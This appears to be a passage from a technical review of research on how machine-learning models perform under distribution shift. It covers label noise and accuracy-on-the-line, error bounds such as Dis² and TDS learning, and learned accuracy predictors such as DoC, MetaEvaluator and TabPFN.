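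Label noise may be one reason that higher accuracy on old data sometimes comes with lower accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fit every training label, including wrong ones. In one experiment, the networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour was correlated with its label. The new data had clean labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. When the training labels had little noise, accuracy on the old and new data rose together, but with more noise, accuracy on the new data fell as accuracy on the old data rose.

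They saw the same reversal among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where region was correlated with the label and the label-noise probability was 0.5. When the labels were clean, accuracy on old data was positively correlated with accuracy on new data. This correlation was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller networks kept the networks from fitting them exactly. In these experiments, a spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relationship between the two accuracies.

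A model that fits a wrong label exactly has to use details that set that example apart, including nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. Using these features may do little harm on the source data, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved that such a shift harms the accuracy of linear classifiers when three conditions hold: the weights on the nuisance features are not negligible, the shift tends to push against those weights, and the classifier's scores are small compared with the total push.

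For example, suppose each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves the feature by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature then lowers the score by 0.05 on average, so 40 such features lower it by 2. If the classifier's positive scores on the source are all at most 1, the theorem implies that at least 71% of its correct positive answers become wrong. Additional data can make this worse, because it contains more wrong labels to fit. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

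### Did the benchmarks favour a line?

If the benchmarks rarely contain harmful shifts, their many straight lines are weak evidence about what will happen elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that most still show a line. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation must reverse on the target or become much less informative.

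Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The lines can still be useful for prediction, since many real shifts may also leave spurious correlations intact. But counting the benchmarks that have a line doesn't tell us how often one will appear in practice.

A linear trend in accuracy over a whole dataset can also hide a subgroup on which the models rank in the opposite order. Suppose model A gets 90% of ordinary target images right and 40% of unusual ones, while model B gets 80% and 50%. If 30% of the images are unusual, A is more accurate overall, 75% to 71%. At a site where 60% are unusual, B is more accurate, 62% to 60%.

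*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such hidden groups in standard benchmarks by selecting the target examples that make the correlation between source and target accuracy as negative as possible. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full target set but −0.60 for a selected subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged central chest area.

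A search for negative correlations could find some by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used separate groups of models to select the images and to test the result. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversal. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged from about three quarters of the chest X-rays and half of a collection of online comments to 6% of a set of sketches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that a positive line is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the published version that it "can be" one.

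Finding these subsets required target labels. A hospital without them cannot tell from the overall line whether its patients resemble the group for which the model that scores better on old data is the worse choice.

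## Can error under shift be bounded with a guarantee?

An upper bound on target error can be guaranteed, but only with an assumption about the target labels. One approach works on ordinary deep networks and assumes that the true labels reduce the model's accuracy no more than labels designed to reduce it. The other assumes nothing about the target inputs, but it covers only restricted families of functions and may abstain.

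### A critic in place of the truth

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) introduce Dis² in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They then calculate how much the model's error would rise from source to target if the critic were always right.

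The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is how much more often they disagree on the target than on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)].

Let y* be the function that gives every input its true label. A model's disagreement with y* is its error, so

R(h, Q) = R(h, P) + Δ(h, y*).

This equation always holds, because Δ(h, y*) is simply the target error minus the source error. We cannot measure Δ(h, y*) without target labels, but we can measure the model's discrepancy with a critic c. The method's one assumption is

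Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c),

where c is the critic that training actually finds, which may not be the best possible one.

Hoeffding's inequality then adds a margin for finite samples. With n_P labelled source examples and n_Q target inputs, none of them used in training, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h, Q) ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, c) + √((n_P + 4n_Q)·ln(1/δ)/(2·n_P·n_Q)).

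The 4 appears because each source example affects two of the measured quantities. An example adds 1/n_P to the total if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, and subtracts 1/n_P if the model is right and the critic disagrees. This range is twice as wide as it would be for a single error rate, and Hoeffding's inequality squares the range, so the 2 becomes a 4.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples from each distribution, the measured source error is 0.08, and the measured discrepancy is 0.25. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.027, so the target error is at most about 0.36.

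In the earlier example with inputs a and b, the source error was 0.20. Of the four possible classifiers, the critic with the largest discrepancy always predicts 1. It disagrees with the model on the a's, which are 50% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.10. With unlimited data, the bound is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. It holds under covariate shift, where the true error is 0.18, and under label shift, where the true error is 0.22, but fails under the worst concept shift, where the true error is 1.

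### Is the assumption reasonable?

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling term. This looks circular, because it limits the error by assuming a limit. They reply that the assumption is at least simple enough to judge. The critic is trained to make the model look as bad as possible, while the true labels are not chosen in response to the model. If the critics are varied enough, one of them should imply a larger rise in error than the true labels do.

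But if the critics are too varied, the bound becomes useless. Take the earlier classifier that always predicted 0, with odd-numbered points as the source and even-numbered points as the target. If the critics are threshold rules, the bound is 0.002. This bound holds if the even points have label 0, but fails if they have label 1, because the true error is then 1. If the critics include every possible function, one of them disagrees with the classifier on exactly the even points, so the bound is 1 whatever the labels are.

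The HΔH-divergence bound allows for unfavourable labels by adding λ, the smallest joint error. Dis² relies on its assumption instead, and it compares critics only with the model in question rather than comparing all pairs of classifiers.

For deep networks, Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critics to linear functions of either the network's last-layer features or its raw class scores. Earlier studies suggested that linear functions of last-layer features can come close to the true labels even under large shifts. Using only the class scores gives a smaller family of critics and a tighter bound. When they kept fewer combinations of the features instead, the bounds also tightened, but eventually many of them no longer held.

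### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image datasets at 99% confidence, using networks trained in several ways. In the table, a prediction "holds" if the true error is no higher than predicted. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Predictions that held | Average gap from true error | Average shortfall when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
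| COT | 25.5% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Dis², all features | 100% | 28.1 | none failed |
| Dis², class scores | 98.9% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Dis², class scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

The reliable versions of the bound are loose. If the true error is 20%, a typical bound from the class scores would be about 35%, which may be too high to help someone decide whether to use the model.

ATC and COT are point estimates, which would hold as lower bounds on accuracy about half the time if they erred equally often in both directions. They held only about a quarter of the time because they usually overstated accuracy. The overstatement grew as true accuracy fell, so it was worst under large shifts.

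A safety margin fixes part of this problem. Rosenfeld and Garg added a constant to each estimate, chosen on the other datasets so that 95% of estimates would not understate the error. ATC and COT then both met that condition 94.4% of the time, with average gaps of 15.0 points for ATC and 14.0 for COT, about the same as Dis². When they did understate the error, ATC was off by 8.8 points on average and COT by 6.5. Dis² is therefore more useful to someone worried about rare, large failures than to someone who wants a good estimate on average.

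The main exception was networks with domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that do not reveal whether an input comes from the source or the target. A critic needs that information to disagree with the model more often on the target than on the source. Given equal numbers of source and target inputs, a rule that labels an input "target" whenever the critic and the model disagree is right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, or 62.5% for a discrepancy of 0.25. If training removes so much information that no such rule does better than 50%, no critic can have a positive discrepancy, and the bound stays near the source error however many mistakes the model makes on the target. For these networks, the bound from class scores held only 75% of the time and understated the error by 4.8 points on average when it failed. The bound from all the features always held.

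Once target labels are available, they can sometimes confirm that the assumption was true. This happens when the measured error is so far below the bound that chance is not a plausible explanation. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to shifts with at least 500 target examples, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. It confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts when the bound used all the features and 25.7% when it used the class scores. The bound using all the features passes more often because it is looser, leaving more room above the true error. The confirmation comes too late to help with the shift being tested, but it can support using the method on similar ones.

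### Tighter bounds and better critics

The bound may be loose partly because some inputs are common in both distributions. Training pushes the critic to agree with the model on such an input because it occurs in the source, and to disagree because it occurs in the target. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) found that this conflict can make critics disagree more than necessary. Its method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then weights each target input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target.

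ODD also assumes that mistakes in the overlapping region add no more to the target error than to the source error. This fails in the earlier clinic example, where the error rose from 4.8% to 16% even though both distributions contained scans from old and new machines. Dis² would still give a valid bound there if its critics could recognise the machine, because a critic that disagrees with the model on every scan from an old machine has a discrepancy of 0.4, which is larger than the 0.112 rise in error.

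In Mishra and Liu's tests without domain-adversarial networks, ODD reduced the average gap of the class-score bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of bounds that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, below the 99% that the guarantee is supposed to provide. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a different problem, in the loss used to train the critic. Standard training cannot maximise a count of disagreements, so Dis² and ODD use a smooth loss. With more than two classes, the critic that minimises this loss may not have the largest discrepancy. With ten classes, for instance, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with the model on any input whose source frequency is between 56% and 100% of its target frequency,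 even though disagreeing there would raise the discrepancy. The trained critic can therefore make the bound too low, even with unlimited data.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's answer. They prove that minimising this loss maximises the discrepancy if data are unlimited and the critic can be any function. In experiments, minimising this loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. It also did better when they altered target images to make the bound fail. But the critics used in practice were still linear, and when the permitted failure rate was small, both the old and new bounds failed more often than permitted.

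### Learners that may refuse

Dis² relies on a search that may miss the worst critic. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask when an efficient algorithm can prove that no function in a family would cause a large error. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either outputs a classifier or refuses. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, it must have two properties:

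- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The framework, called TDS learning for short, makes no assumption about the target inputs, but its basic version assumes that a single function in the family gives the correct label for every source and target input. The more general "agnostic" version allows any labels, but it only guarantees an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term proportional to λ.

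If the shift only swaps the "cat" and "dog" labels, as in the earlier example, the learner has to accept. Every classifier's source and target errors then add up to 1, so λ is 1. The agnostic guarantee is still correct but useless, and the learner cannot detect this.

### Matching moments

The learner decides whether to accept by comparing moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. The earlier linear example shows why this works. The model's two coefficients were too high by 0.1 and 0.5, so its squared error on an input is

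(0.1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂)² = 0.01·x₁² + 0.1·x₁x₂ + 0.25·x₂².

The average error depends only on the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². If these three averages match on the source and the target, so does the error, however else the distributions differ. In the example, the average of x₂² rose from 0.04 to 1, so the learner would refuse.

For classifiers, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and predicts its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials has degree 2k, so if the source and target moments match up to degree 2k, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target.

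The true classifier is usually not a polynomial, so the proof places it between two polynomials, one never above it and the other never below it. The average squared gap between the two polynomials is small on the source, and matching moments keep it small on the target. The argument holds even for inputs that the source never produces, because the true classifier lies between the polynomials at every possible input.

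With 100 input variables, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. For halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary) and normally distributed source inputs, the agnostic method takes time that grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), where d is the number of input variables and ε is the error. For an error of 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Klivans and colleagues have a much faster method for boundaries that pass through the origin. With enough source data, all the boundaries that still fit are close together, so they disagree only on a thin wedge of inputs. The learner can accept if few target inputs fall in the wedge. If the labels contain no errors, combining this idea with moment matching reduces the time for general halfspaces to roughly d^(log(1/ε)).

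Some families have no efficient TDS learner. For convex sets with normally distributed inputs, ordinary learning takes time exponential in about √d, but any TDS learner takes time exponential in d.

### Guarantees for neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to networks that predict numbers. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the target is at most the sum of the lowest source error in the family, λ and ε.

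The method turns the network problem into kernel regression. It builds features from source and target samples, then tests whether the averages of the features' squares and products are nearly the same on both distributions. These averages play the same role as the overlaps in the exact formula for kernel regression.

The table shows how the running time grows when the source inputs have limited size. Here d is the number of inputs, M limits the size of the labels, t is the number of layers and k is the number of units in the first hidden layer. The other network parameters are bounded by constants.

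| Network | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU unit | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Several layers of sigmoid units | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Several layers, any activation with slope at most 1 | polynomial in d and M, times about 2^O(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε) |

The first result is practical in principle, since the time does not grow exponentially with any of these quantities. The last result covers the widest range of networks, but the exponent is about 2,560, before constants and logarithms, for a network far smaller than an image classifier (two hidden layers, with 16 units in the first) at ε = 0.1.

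These results also require that rare source inputs do not dominate the averages of polynomials, so that the test passes when there is no shift. If source inputs can be arbitrarily large, the tails of their distribution must fall off fast enough, and the method takes much longer. The method makes no assumption about the target inputs, but the target labels cannot be arbitrarily extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on the labels is necessary, because a few enormous labels could produce a large squared error that cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

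### The cost of refusal

The definition only requires a learner to accept when the input distribution has not changed at all, so a learner can satisfy it and still be of little use. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) makes a similar criticism of testable learning, an earlier framework without distribution shift, in which a learner may reject when the data departs even slightly from the assumed distribution. Some TDS learners tolerate more change, such as the one for halfspaces through the origin, which can accept any target distribution from a broad class that includes the standard normal.

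A learner that uses moment matching can also refuse when the shift is harmless. In the linear example, one of the two models had an error of 0.02 on both source and target. The moments don't depend on the model, so the learner would refuse for both.

Another drawback is that the whole target is rejected, even if most of it is familiar. If 90% of a hospital's scans are familiar and 10% come from a new machine, it would be better to reject only the 10%. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a selector that accepts or rejects each input. The selector may reject at most a share ε of source inputs, and at most a share ε of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified.

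PQ learning puts no limit on how many target inputs the selector refuses. Its accuracy guarantee caps wrong accepted answers at a fraction ε of all target inputs, including refused ones, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be much higher than ε when the selector refuses most inputs. If ε is 5% and the selector accepts only 10% of target inputs, half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

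Refusing single inputs seems harder than refusing a whole dataset. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that an efficient method for one gives an efficient method for the other, if both have to work for every source distribution. They run a TDS learner and, if it accepts, use its classifier on all inputs. If it refuses, it has detected a difference between the two samples, which gives a weak rule for telling source inputs from target inputs. Repeating this process divides the inputs into three kinds of region:

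- Where the TDS learner accepts, the method uses its classifier.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from the target, the selector refuses them. This loses few source inputs.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from the source, any label will do, because few target inputs fall there.

PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be hard without assumptions about the source inputs. The equivalence means that TDS learning of halfspaces is hard without them too, even though halfspaces are a simple family. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn halfspaces efficiently with no assumptions about either input distribution if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

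### A tighter guarantee from multiaccuracy

The agnostic guarantee can be loose even without a shift. If the best classifier in the family has an error of 5%, λ is 10%, because it is the sum of that classifier's source and target errors. A standard form of the guarantee adds the best source error again, so the bound is 15% plus ε.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra 5%. He defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h as the largest value, over all functions f in the family, of

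Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − R(f, P).

This value is large if some function fits the source labels well but often disagrees with h on the target. We can estimate it without target labels. It limits the target error by the same argument as in the HΔH-divergence bound. If f* is the function with the smallest joint error, h and f* disagree on the target at most R(f*, P) plus the shift multiaccuracy error of the time. Adding R(f*, Q) gives

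R(h, Q) ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error.

A predictor with a lower error bound can have a higher target error. In the example with a and b, the original classifier's shift multiaccuracy error is 0.20. Under covariate shift, λ is 0.38, so the bound is 0.58, compared with 0.68 from HΔH-divergence. A predictor that outputs 1 at random for 10% of a's and 70% of b's, matching the source label frequencies, has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.06 and a bound of 0.44. But its target error is about 0.28, while the original classifier's is 0.18.

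Stavropoulos shows that learners can meet the new standard in roughly the time that known methods take to meet the old one. He also proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, certifying halfspaces with normally distributed inputs takes time that grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε.

### Restricting the critics or the model

Neither Dis² nor TDS learning can confirm its assumption about the target labels from unlabelled data, but Dis²'s assumption is weaker in one respect. Basic TDS learning requires the true labelling function to belong to its family of functions. Dis² requires only that some critic in its family implies at least as large a rise in error as the true function does, which can hold even if the true function is outside the family. But Dis² depends on training to find such a critic, whereas a TDS learner proves that no function in its family would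 imply a large rise in error.

That proof requires more data as the family becomes more expressive. Stavropoulos shows that the amount needed under his definition depends on how well the family can fit random labels. If the family can fit them on m examples, a learner that aims for a small ε needs at least on the order of √m examples. If it can fit them on samples of any size, no finite amount of data is enough. Dis² can still give a bound for a network from such a family, because it restricts only the critics and not the network.

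## Can a predictor of performance be learned from past shifts?

A predictor trained on past shifts can often estimate a model's accuracy on new data to within a few percentage points if the new shift resembles the past ones. The predictor can learn how accuracy changed in past shifts because labels were eventually available, whereas unlabelled target data alone cannot provide this information. But the predictor is itself a trained model, so it can fail on kinds of shift missing from its training.

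Each training example for this kind of predictor pairs a model with a whole shifted dataset, rather than being a single labelled image as for an ordinary classifier. The input is a list of numbers describing the shift, and the label is the model's measured accuracy on that dataset. Once trained, the predictor can estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset from its description alone. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning from many related tasks so that a new task needs little or no labelled data.

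### Regression over altered datasets

Few organisations have labels from thousands of real shifts, so Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made artificial shifts. They took a labelled set of images, replaced the backgrounds with patches of other photographs, and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. Repeating this with random settings gave 3,000 altered sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday objects. The objects in the images stayed the same, so the original labels still applied and the classifier's accuracy on each set was easy to measure.

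They described each shift by the Fréchet distance between the source and target features in the classifier's last hidden layer:

distance = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P·Σ_Q)^(1/2)),

where μ_P and μ_Q are the average features and Σ_P and Σ_Q their covariance matrices. For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Across the altered sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91.

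Deng and Zheng trained two predictors. One fits a straight line to distance and accuracy. The other is a small neural network that also receives the average features and a summary of their covariances. The table compares their estimates on five real datasets with those of a rule that counts an answer as correct if the classifier's confidence is above 0.7.

| Target dataset | True accuracy | Confidence above 0.7 | Straight line | Neural network |
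|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5% | 10.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Scanned digits (USPS) | 64.1% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Objects (Pascal) | 86.1% | 88.3% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Objects (Caltech) | 93.4% | 93.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 88.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The neural network's root-mean-square error was 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on objects. The confidence rule's error on objects was only 1.5 points with the best cut-off, but it rose to 7.0 with a cut-off of 0.9, and choosing the best cut-off requires target labels.

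The straight line failed on Caltech because the collection's plain backgrounds are very different from those in the training photographs. This made the distance large, even though plain backgrounds make objects easier to recognise. The neural network could learn from the features themselves that some large shifts are harmless, but it needed many altered sets to do so. The straight line worked about as well with 50 sets as with hundreds.

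The method assumes that artificial alterations can approximate real shifts. Deng and Zheng point out that if the target contained entirely different classes, the predictor would still return an accuracy, which would be wrong. The altered sets also keep the original labels, so training on them does not expose the predictor to concept shift.

### From artificial shifts to natural ones

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether a predictor fitted on artificial shifts also works on natural ones. They fitted linear regressions to ImageNet classifiers' results on artificially corrupted images, then used them to predict the accuracy of 12 networks on six natural shifts, including sketches and video frames.

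Their own description of a shift was the difference of confidences (DoC), the classifier's average confidence on the source minus its average confidence on the target. Suppose a classifier has a source accuracy of 76%, and its average confidence falls from 80% on the source to 65% on the target. The simplest version of the method subtracts the 15-point fall from the source accuracy and predicts 61%. If accuracy fell 1.2 times as much as confidence in past shifts, the regression version could learn that ratio and predict 58%.

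The table gives average errors in percentage points for predictors that learned only from artificial shifts, including their errors on ImageNet-A's deliberately difficult photographs.

| Method | New artificial shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy stays the same | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| DoC with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

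On new artificial shifts, the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, it did worse than average confidence, which needs no training. A test on artificial shifts alone would therefore have made the Fréchet distance look as useful as DoC. Two measures based on how easily a second classifier could separate source data from target data were hardly better than assuming that accuracy stays the same.

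A distance between features measures how far the inputs have moved, but the loss of accuracy per unit of distance can differ greatly between blurred photographs and sketches. A fall in confidence is closer to the fall in accuracy we want to predict. Even without regression, DoC had an error of only 7.2 points on natural shifts, so learning from past shifts reduced the error by another 2.2 points. But DoC was less accurate than average confidence on two kinds of artificial blur, and its advantage shrank sharply for networks trained on artificial corruptions.

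### Learning across models

These regressions must be refitted for every new classifier, because models can react differently to the same shift. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train one predictor, MetaEvaluator, that can adapt to new models. They treat each model in a reference pool as a separate task.

MetaEvaluator describes a shift with three distances between the model's outputs on its training data and on the target. These are the Fréchet distance, a measure that gives more weight to rare examples, and one that compares the distributions along many directions. A small neural network g then predicts

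accuracy = g(s, c),

where s is the description of the shift and c is a context vector of 512 numbers belonging to the model. To see why c helps, suppose one model loses half a point of accuracy per unit of distance and another loses 1.5 points. A single regression would predict a loss of 10 points for both at a distance of 10, but the true losses are 5 and 15. With a context vector, the same network can represent both models.

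Training and use proceed as follows:

1. Run each reference model on many labelled datasets, and record the description of the shift and the accuracy for each.
2. Adjust the model's context vector to reduce the prediction error on some of these datasets, leaving the shared network fixed.
3. Adjust the shared network to reduce the error on other datasets, leaving the context vectors fixed. Repeat these two adjustments across the pool.
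4. For a new model, start a new context vector and adjust it in three steps using labelled datasets from the existing collection.
5. Describe the shift to the unlabelled target, and predict the accuracy.

The method uses no target labels, but step 4 needs labelled data from elsewhere. Each labelled dataset contains 10,000 examples drawn from a synthetic collection of about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million questions paired with database queries. The same labels can be reused for every new model, so adapting the method to one takes only a minute or two.

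Pham and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on turning ordinary questions into database queries. The table gives average errors in percentage points. A dash means that they tested a method on only one of the two tasks.

| Method | Database queries | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| DoC | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| Disagreement between training runs | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Evaluation with synthetic labels | 14.2 | 14.0 |
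| Deng and Zheng's regression | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Average over nearest labelled datasets | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Average over most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Detector of query errors | 9.6 | – |
| Self-training ensemble | – | 10.1 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Pham and colleagues report an average of 11.3 for the ensemble, but its results for the five models average 10.1. For five language models for which only the generated text is available, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, MetaEvaluator's error was 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the best alternative.

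The most informative comparison is between MetaEvaluator and the two averages over similar labelled datasets, because the averages use the same descriptions of the shift and the new model's measured accuracy on labelled data. MetaEvaluator's error was less than half of theirs, so learning how accuracy varies across models and shifts predicts accuracy better than averaging over similar cases. The gap between MetaEvaluator and the older methods is harder to interpret, because ATC and DoC did much worse here than in their developers' tests, which used different targets.

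Labelling 75 random target examples would also give an average error of about 3.7 points if the true accuracy is near 80%. MetaEvaluator is therefore most useful when even 75 labels are unavailable, or when many models and datasets need checking. Pham and colleagues list calibrated intervals among their aims, but their procedure returns only a point estimate.

### Networks trained on simulated tasks

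Meta-learning can also train a model to estimate its own uncertainty. Neural processes and prior-fitted networks train on many simulated tasks, each containing some labelled examples and some unlabelled inputs. The network uses the labelled examples to predict a probability distribution over the label of each unlabelled input. It does the same on a new task without further training.

This procedure approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose half of the simulated tasks use a coin that lands heads 50% of the time, and the other half use a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Among tasks that begin with three heads, about 85% use the biased coin, so the next toss lands heads 84% of the time. A network that minimises its average logarithmic loss learns to output 84%, which is what Bayes' rule gives. The simulator takes the place of the prior, and training the network removes the need to calculate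 a posterior.

In the same example, if a new coin lands heads only 10% of the time, even exact Bayesian prediction would settle on 50%, because the fair coin is the closest one in the simulator. More tosses would not help. A trained network might not even reach 50%, since its training provides little guidance on how to respond to such a long run of tails.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations*, tested a milder change. Their neural process learned functions of the form

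f(x) = a·x + sin(b·x) + c

from at most ten noisy points. In the training tasks, b followed a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In the test tasks, the mean was 3. The two sets of tasks overlap heavily, but values of b above 4 make up 16% of the test tasks and only 2% of the training tasks. The network predicted the test tasks less well, and its performance fell further as b moved beyond the values common in training.

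A version of the network that also received the true value of b had a much smaller gap between training and test tasks, and it still worked for values of b it had not seen. This remedy requires knowing what has changed and by how much. That information may be unavailable for a real shift, such as a new hospital with different patients and scanners.

A network's uncertainty can give some warning that its predictions are unreliable. *Enhanced Transformer architecture for in-context learning of dynamical systems* (2024) describes a network trained to predict the behaviour of simulated physical systems. When 256 test systems received a new kind of input signal, the network's error rose to about 2.4 times its usual size, and its uncertainty bands widened as well. But the bands predict the error only if they widen by the right amount. Two hours of further training on the new signal brought the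 error close to the noise level. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022) describes a method designed to detect when the labelled examples come from an unfamiliar task. It can warn a user not to trust a prediction, but detecting an unfamiliar task is different from estimating the error on it.

### Prior-fitted networks under shift

The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on roughly 130 million synthetic datasets. That is far more than any collection of real past shifts, but it does not necessarily prepare the network for a shift, because the labelled examples and the new inputs in each synthetic task normally come from the same distribution.

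In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 and a similar network, TabICL v2, on 14 shifts. Seven involved ordinary tables, such as medical and financial records, and seven involved features that other networks had extracted from images or text. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 points on income data to a loss of 83.5 points on forest-cover data. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, the paper's threshold for a harmful shift.

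They also tested a version of TabPFN trained on simulated tasks whose underlying process changes over time. This was a direct attempt to learn from simulated past shifts, but it did not close the gap. Target accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average and by 2.2 points on the harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful.

The networks' confidence did respond to the shifts. An alarm based on it went off in at least 96% of trials on six of the seven harmful shifts and in 74% on the other. But the alarm also went off in every trial on the income data, where accuracy had risen.

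Nguyen and colleagues propose a different alarm, CALD. It briefly retrains the network's final layers to contradict the network's original predictions on the new data while staying correct on a labelled source sample. This is easier when the new data are unlike the source, so an unusually low loss on the source sample triggers the alarm. With the better of the two networks for each dataset, CALD detected six harmful shifts in at least 99% of trials. It stayed silent on the harmless shift in the income data, but nearly always raised a false alarm on two other harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for these results using data already known to be shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

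The type of shift matters too. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared an earlier TabPFN with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, on nine shifted datasets. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift, with a larger lead under concept shift. More labelled examples may not fix this. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites theoretical work by Nagler showing that the design of networks like TabPFN does not by itself guarantee that their predictions approach the truth on tasks that differ arbitrarily from those in training.

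### A shift among shifts

The main objection to learning a predictor from past shifts is that the predictor may fail on a shift unlike those it was trained on, just as a classifier may fail on data unlike its training data.

The impossibility result still applies when the predictor is learned. In the earlier example with inputs a and b, covariate shift and label shift gave different target errors but identical unlabelled data. Any description of the shift calculated from those data is also identical, so a learned predictor must return the same estimate in both cases. Past shifts can show how often each kind has occurred, but those frequencies may not hold for the next shift.

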